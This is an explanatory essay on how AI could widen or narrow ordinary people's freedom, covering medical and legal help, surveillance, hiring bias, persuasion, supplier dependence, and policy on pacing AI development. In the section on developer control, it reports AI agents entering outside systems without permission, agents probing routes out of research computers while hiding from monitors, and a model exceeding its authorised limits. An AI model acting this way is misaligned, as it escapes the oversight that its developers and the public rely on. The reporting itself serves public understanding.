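People seem to have trouble using medical advice from AI. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Many of those who consulted the models left out important symptoms or did not recognise the right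 answer among several suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones.

Cheap expert help should benefit the clerk most where she has a right and lacks only the time or knowledge to use it. The research organisation KFF found that Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. An AI system could write the clerk's appeal in a minute. Insurers could respond by using AI to refuse more claims, but they would still have to answer appeals from people who now give up.

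A selective university is a different kind of gatekeeper, because a place there is a positional good. If every applicant had an excellent tutor, the university would still have the same number of places, and the clerk would be no more likely to get in.

### Tools for disabled people

Some of the largest gains have gone to people who could barely communicate. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues in California reported implanting electrodes in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease whose speech strangers could no longer understand. Software with a 125,000-word vocabulary turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. He could talk with his family again at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed. The study involved only one patient, and the device required brain surgery.

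Blind people already use AI every day to describe photographs. Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked 16 blind and partially sighted people to keep a diary while using such an app, and in 2024 reported an average satisfaction score of 2.76 out of 5. In a second study, an app with a newer kind of model scored 4.15, although the early results covered only six people. They trusted the newer app even to read out medicine doses, where a mistake could hurt them.

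A blind man who can use AI to read his bank statement does not have to show it to his brother. In one of Sen's cases, a disabled woman has servants, so she does not need to rely on anyone's goodwill to leave the house. A machine that obeyed her would put her in the same position. She might still meet a café owner who didn't want her there, or an employer who assumed she could not do the job.

### What household appliances did

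The history of housework is a test of whether machines free people from what others expect of them. In the 1940s, an American study timed a farmer's wife, Mrs Verett, as she washed and ironed 38 pounds of laundry. The work took her about eight and a half hours by hand and under two and a half with electrical equipment.

In *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in Invention & Technology, Ruth Schwartz Cowan reports that the average time American housewives spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Standards of cleanliness had risen so far that by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Cars also created new work, as shops stopped delivering and mothers began driving children who had once walked. Cowan accepts that machines made housework less exhausting, which let women combine it with a job, but she thinks most women took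 jobs because they needed the money.

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, give appliances much more credit. In their model, married women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Better household technology alone would produce 28 of those points, while the narrowing gap between men's and women's pay alone would produce only 10. The remaining 13 come from the two together, since higher pay attracts more women into jobs once machines have freed their time.

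Greenwood and colleagues cite figures that show weekly housework falling from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, found that the historian who made the early estimates behind this view had mistakenly used a table that added servants' and relatives' hours to the housewife's. Ramey estimates that women aged 18 to 64 did 47 hours of housework and family care a week in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. Most homes got electricity, running water and the main appliances before the steepest fall. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 over the century.

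Ramey also uses a simple model to show why appliances need not reduce housework. If their price halves, families use 2^ε times as much equipment per hour of housework, where ε measures how easily equipment can replace a person's time. If ε is 1, they use twice as much, and women divide their time between housework and paid work as before. Women shift towards paid work only if ε is greater than 1.

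Home robots might free up people's time more easily than washing machines did, because a washing machine still needs someone to load it, fold the clothes and put them away. But people could also expect more of one another. The economists Garey and Valerie Ramey found that American mothers with degrees spent over nine more hours a week on childcare after the mid-1990s, and attribute the increase to fiercer competition for college places. If robots cleaned everyone's homes, other parents might spend the hours they saved coaching their children, and the clerk could feel obliged to do the same.

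### Watching people and judging them

People often escape a rule because nobody has time to enforce it, but software can count every keystroke of forty clerks at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms and reported in 2025 that 90 per cent of the American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

Governments can enforce social norms in the same way. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that approved users of a phone app in Iran can report a car carrying a woman without a headscarf, and the police then text the owner that they may impound it. If her father or husband owns the car, the message also gives him a reason to police her. A jealous husband could do much of this monitoring himself with an AI system that read his wife's messages and tracked her phone.

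People who live on public payments are especially exposed to errors in automated government checks. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to compare benefit payments with tax records. It spread people's yearly earnings evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for only six months appeared to have earned money while claiming benefits. A court found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Many had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. An unconditional income would avoid this particular error because the government would not need to check anyone's earnings.

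Automated decisions can also repeat old prejudices. When Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models on otherwise similar CVs in 2024, the models preferred those with names common among white Americans in 85 per cent of comparisons. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that several other models favoured Black and female applicants once the test included realistic details about the employer. People discriminate too. When Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies, applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back.

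A hiring system shared by many employers could do more harm than a prejudiced manager, even if it were fairer on average. If ten employers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of rejecting an applicant, the chance that all ten do is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same software and accept its verdict, the chance is 50 per cent. But a regulator can test one program with thousands of invented CVs and order its maker to fix it, which nobody can do with thousands of managers.

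### Persuasion

Someone who cannot order a clerk to do something may still persuade her to do it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after an online chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about another topic did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people with £1 to give away donated 6.6 pence more to charity after talking to a professional fundraiser and 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI.

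AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

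Five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and after four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation. So a single conversation is unlikely to control anyone for long. But the clerk might talk to the same AI every day, and nobody has yet measured what a year of that would do. Persuasive AI could also help her. A tenants' group with no money could make its case as skilfully as a property company, as long as its AI would argue that side.

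### Depending on the supplier

People who let AI do a task may lose the ability to do it themselves, or never acquire it. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. But even experts may lose skill. At four Polish clinics, doctors who had begun using AI to examine the bowel found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something other than AI may explain the drop.

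Losing a skill is harmless if help is always available. Most people cannot shoe a horse and do not miss being able to. The loss matters more when a single supplier can withdraw the help. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting the retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people a limited form of sight. People whose implants failed could not get them repaired, because nobody else made the parts.

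Suppose one company pays the clerk's income, runs the AI that gives her legal and medical advice, and supplies the robot that looks after her father. On Pettit's view, the company dominates her more completely than her old employer did, because if she left it she would lose her income, her adviser and her father's carer at once, rather than just her wage and perhaps her insurance.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could also decide which positions its AI will argue for. This would give the supplier influence over public debate even if everyone had equal access to the AI.

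Competition would help if she could switch easily. She would need to take her records with her, and a rival's robot would have to work with her father's equipment. She could also run a freely available model on her own computer. No company could turn it off, but it might be less capable than the best commercial models. The law could require implant makers to pay in advance for years of repairs. The most useful protection may be getting her income from one source and her AI from another, so that neither could take away everything she relied on.

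### Constraints that consist in other people's choices

Even if a machine lifted the clerk's father out of bed, he could still disapprove of her, her neighbours could still look down on her, and a man she loved could still decline to marry her. More output does not remove these limits, because they depend on what other people think and decide. Technology can sometimes change the circumstances in which people form their opinions. Ramey mentions birth control pills as one possible reason why women's housework fell so quickly after 1965, but she also mentions the women's movement, which had to persuade people.

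Some social constraints, such as prejudice, are worth trying to end, but others exist because other people are free too. If a man wants to marry a woman who doesn't want to marry him, her refusal limits how he can live. Removing that limit would require taking away her right to refuse. An AI persuasive enough to win her consent to anything would come close to doing that.

Promises and duties also limit people, but many people would not want to live without them. If the clerk could drop a promise whenever it became inconvenient, it would be worth little to the person she made it to. Her daughter did not agree to depend on her and can't leave, so the clerk has a duty to look after her even when she doesn't feel like it.

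Her father is a harder case. If he wants her to visit every Sunday and she lives in a house he owns because she has nowhere else to go, his request is close to an order. If she has her own income and he has good carers, she can refuse without ruining either of them, though he may still be hurt. She may decide to visit anyway, but she would then have accepted the obligation herself.

Making it easy to leave could also weaken ties that people value. A couple who could each live comfortably alone might separate after a bad year they would otherwise have got through, and later regret it. People might also put less effort into getting along if an AI companion were always available and never annoyed. In a four-week chatbot trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people in 2025, those who used the chatbot most each day ended up lonelier and spent less time with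 others. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round.

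## Whether the transition can be controlled

Decisions that companies and governments are making now will partly determine whether a billing clerk loses out to AI or lives well without a job. Some people argue that competition makes it impossible to pace AI deliberately, because any company or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Others think rivals could slow down together if they could check on each other and their leaders wanted to slow down.

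People who debate the transition use "control" to mean keeping AI systems within the limits people set, choosing how fast AI improves, or deciding who gains from it. One kind of control does not guarantee the others. For example, a company whose AI obeyed every instruction might still race its competitors and keep all the profits.

### Why two careful developers might race

Suppose developers A and B each choose between pacing and racing. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, A's first and B's second.

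| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both developers pace themselves, they share a safer market and get 3 each. If only one races, it captures the market and gets 4, while the other gets nothing. If both race, neither gains a lead and the risk of disaster is high, so each gets 1.

Whatever B does, A scores more by racing. The same is true for B, so they both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace would not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

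### What checking would change

Now suppose that inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a developer that races in secret, early enough for the other one to start racing too. A cheat that they catch gets 1 instead of 4. On average, cheating on a partner that paces then scores 4 − 3*p*, and the partner gets *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the scores become:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
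| A races | 1.3, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does better by doing what the other does, and both prefer pacing together to racing together, which makes this a coordination problem. A does better by pacing if it thinks the chance that B will pace is greater than (1 − *p*)/2*p*, where *p* is the share of cheats that inspectors catch. That threshold is about 6 per cent here. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, it would be 50 per cent. If they caught fewer than a third, A would do better by cheating even if B were certain to pace.

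Checking works only if the developers dislike a race. A developer that expected to win and saw little danger might score an open race at 3.5, and would race even if it could see everything B did. A developer that thought even the winner would probably lose control of its AI might score racing alone at 2 instead of 4, and would pace whenever B did, even without inspectors. Evidence about accidents could therefore partly replace inspection.

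The history of arms control fits this reasoning fairly well. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and continued its secret programme. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the Americans and Soviets stationed inspectors outside each other's factories, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within about three years of the treaty taking effect. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having since developed a banned missile.

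AI is harder to inspect than missiles in one respect, because satellites can detect a data centre large enough to train a leading model but not what its computers are doing. Somebody inside the company would have to check, and be able to tell its rivals what they needed to know.

### Whether developers can control their own systems

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Developers had tried and failed to confine these systems, though they could usually stop an agent once they noticed what it was doing.

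OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research computers. They found some, including previously unknown software flaws, and the company fixed them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest claim, since a more capable agent might exploit a more difficult route. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system.

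Tests can still stop a badly behaved model from reaching the public. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But shelving a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research, and most of the year's accidents involved models that had not yet been released.

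### Pauses for repair

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. It announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the July attack by its agents and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

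In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, after cutting those training runs off from the internet. Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

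These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never stop. But OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, whereas Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and some smaller-scale training continued during the first. Both companies also stopped mainly to repair their own security. A company that cared only about winning might do the same, because a serious accident could ruin it. Neither company has yet stopped for months just to give researchers, governments or workers time to catch up.

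### Promises about pace

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. *The end of voluntary pauses*, published by Transformer, reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the reasoning in the first payoff table, where a developer that paces alone gets nothing. It also makes the policy least useful in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

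Seven months later, Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, and Anthropic committed to accepting the outside evaluators he wanted embedded in each company. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept the evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

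Embedded evaluators could provide the checking that a voluntary agreement lacks, but how much they help depends on whom they can report to. If an evaluator at Anthropic could report only to Anthropic, OpenAI would be no more confident that Anthropic was keeping to the agreed pace. If five companies were involved, four that complied would also have to worry about whether the fifth was complying.

The White House accord of 29 September covered more companies. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An auditor could still embarrass a company that broke the agreement, but the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

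Trump does not want international limits on AI. He told the United Nations General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He objects mainly because he expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and wants that growth, so better inspections to stop other countries from cheating would not be enough to persuade him.

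### What the law can stop

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are the kind of transparency laws Amodei supported at first. Anthropic also backed a similar bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These laws help outsiders find out what companies are doing, but do not limit how quickly companies can train better models.

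The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, makers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in California and using it there.

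In July the EU also postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The National Law Review reports that the rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for some products. Job applicants in the EU would get those protections 16 months later than legislators first planned.

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could overpower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and could review models. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies that broke it could be dissolved. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*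 (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill.

*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the bill's pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice that many. The bill would therefore stop almost any serious attempt to train a new leading model.

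Its definition of superintelligence could be harder to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the criteria, including speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. Current models have done both. If meeting a few of the criteria were enough, the permanent ban might cover products that companies already sell.

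The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, is narrower and has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model, even inside the company, if they found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would let a government stop a particular danger, but hardly set the general pace of AI development, since a slowdown might come too late once a catastrophe was imminent.

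### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Politicians can reasonably treat this as a sign that voters care about AI. But a voter worried about her electricity bill could give the same answer as one worried about human extinction, so the poll does not show how many people want slower progress.

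Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. They would need four Republican senators just to get most bills to a final vote in the Senate. Supporters of the Sanders–Casar and FRONTIER bills would also have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

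A narrower law has better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides state laws only where they are weaker and requires companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. If Trahan goes ahead without him, the bill will be stronger but may lose the Republican votes it needs.

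### Washington and Beijing

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Critics of a one-sided pause say it could give China the lead without making the world safer. To address this objection, the Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed anywhere.

Before Trump and Xi met in May, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the United States and China had reason to talk because criminals could misuse a model from either country to attack the other. In September the two leaders agreed to hold talks on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI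 cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has announced a way to check compliance with the new agreement. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee much control, for example when an officer has three seconds to approve a target that an AI has chosen.

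The warning channel is also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A federal reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act would therefore help American diplomats as well as regulators.

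A good warning channel could prevent a frightened government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to stop cheating, because each government would choose what to report about its own side. To control the pace of AI development together, the two countries would need something closer to the inspections under the 1987 missile treaty, such as counts of advanced chips and visits to data centres.

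The United States and China are moving away from cooperation on chips. Three days before the summit between Trump and Xi, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If each country expects to do well in a race, neither ranks the possible outcomes in a way that would make inspection useful. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

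### Who gains

Governments have done the least about who gains from AI. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies or any general payment to people who lose their jobs to AI. The White House accord covers safety controls, not incomes. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining and grants to employers that keep their staff. He and the Republican senator Mike Rounds also want a commission to study how to help workers as AI changes the job market. Retraining could help the clerk for some years, but not if AI could also do her next job.

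Voters have had more success restricting data centres locally. In November they approved about 33 such measures by Landes's count, and more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's. According to Landes, voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. These measures can protect a town's residents from some of the harms of AI, but they don't give residents a share of the profits, and the company can build elsewhere.

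Local votes still matter, because AI companies need land, power and permits, and local people can refuse them. A town could demand a yearly payment to every household in return for its consent. But people would benefit only if they lived near a data centre, and towns that compete for one may accept very little.

### What delay would cost

Some people oppose slowing AI even if it is possible, because delay could lower incomes and lead to more deaths. Suppose AI would raise growth in a poor country from 2 per cent a year to 10. If average income is $2,000 today, ten years of fast growth would raise it to about $5,190. If the fast growth started a year late, income would reach only about $4,810 over the same ten years. Someone who wants a pause should be able to say what the extra year would achieve.

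Supporters can reply that a country can recover from a year of slow growth, but might never recover from a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control over AI. They can also point out that a pause in training would not stop people from using existing models. Hospitals, schools and insurers have barely begun to use them, and much of the benefit of the next few years may come from wider use. This reply is weaker for someone with an illness that only a better model could help cure.

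### Who controls the controllers

Officials could use a power over AI to reward friends and punish critics. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current secretary's family influenced his decisions about chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. The investigation had just begun in November and may find nothing wrong. But anyone with the power to halt a company's best product would always face such suspicions, and some of the suspicions would be justified.

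Leaving AI unregulated would not remove the danger, because somebody would still decide how fast to develop it. Sanders objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. A law could make emergency orders harder to abuse by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting the company appeal quickly to a court, and ending each order after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. A worldwide limit poses a more serious difficulty, because no court has authority over both Washington and Beijing.

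### Whether rules protect today's leaders

Safety rules can also protect the largest companies from competition. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. A pause in training could protect the leaders even more, because they could go on selling the models they already had while challengers would not be allowed to train one good enough to compete.

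To avoid this, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether the revenue threshold spares them the cost of complying. A large customer might still insist that a small supplier follow the same rules, and investors may ask what will happen when the company grows past the threshold.

Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so the market might have few competitors even without safety rules. But lawmakers could do more to keep new rules from reducing the number further. A levy on the largest companies could pay for independent testing, so that a start-up would not need $20 million to prove its model is safe.
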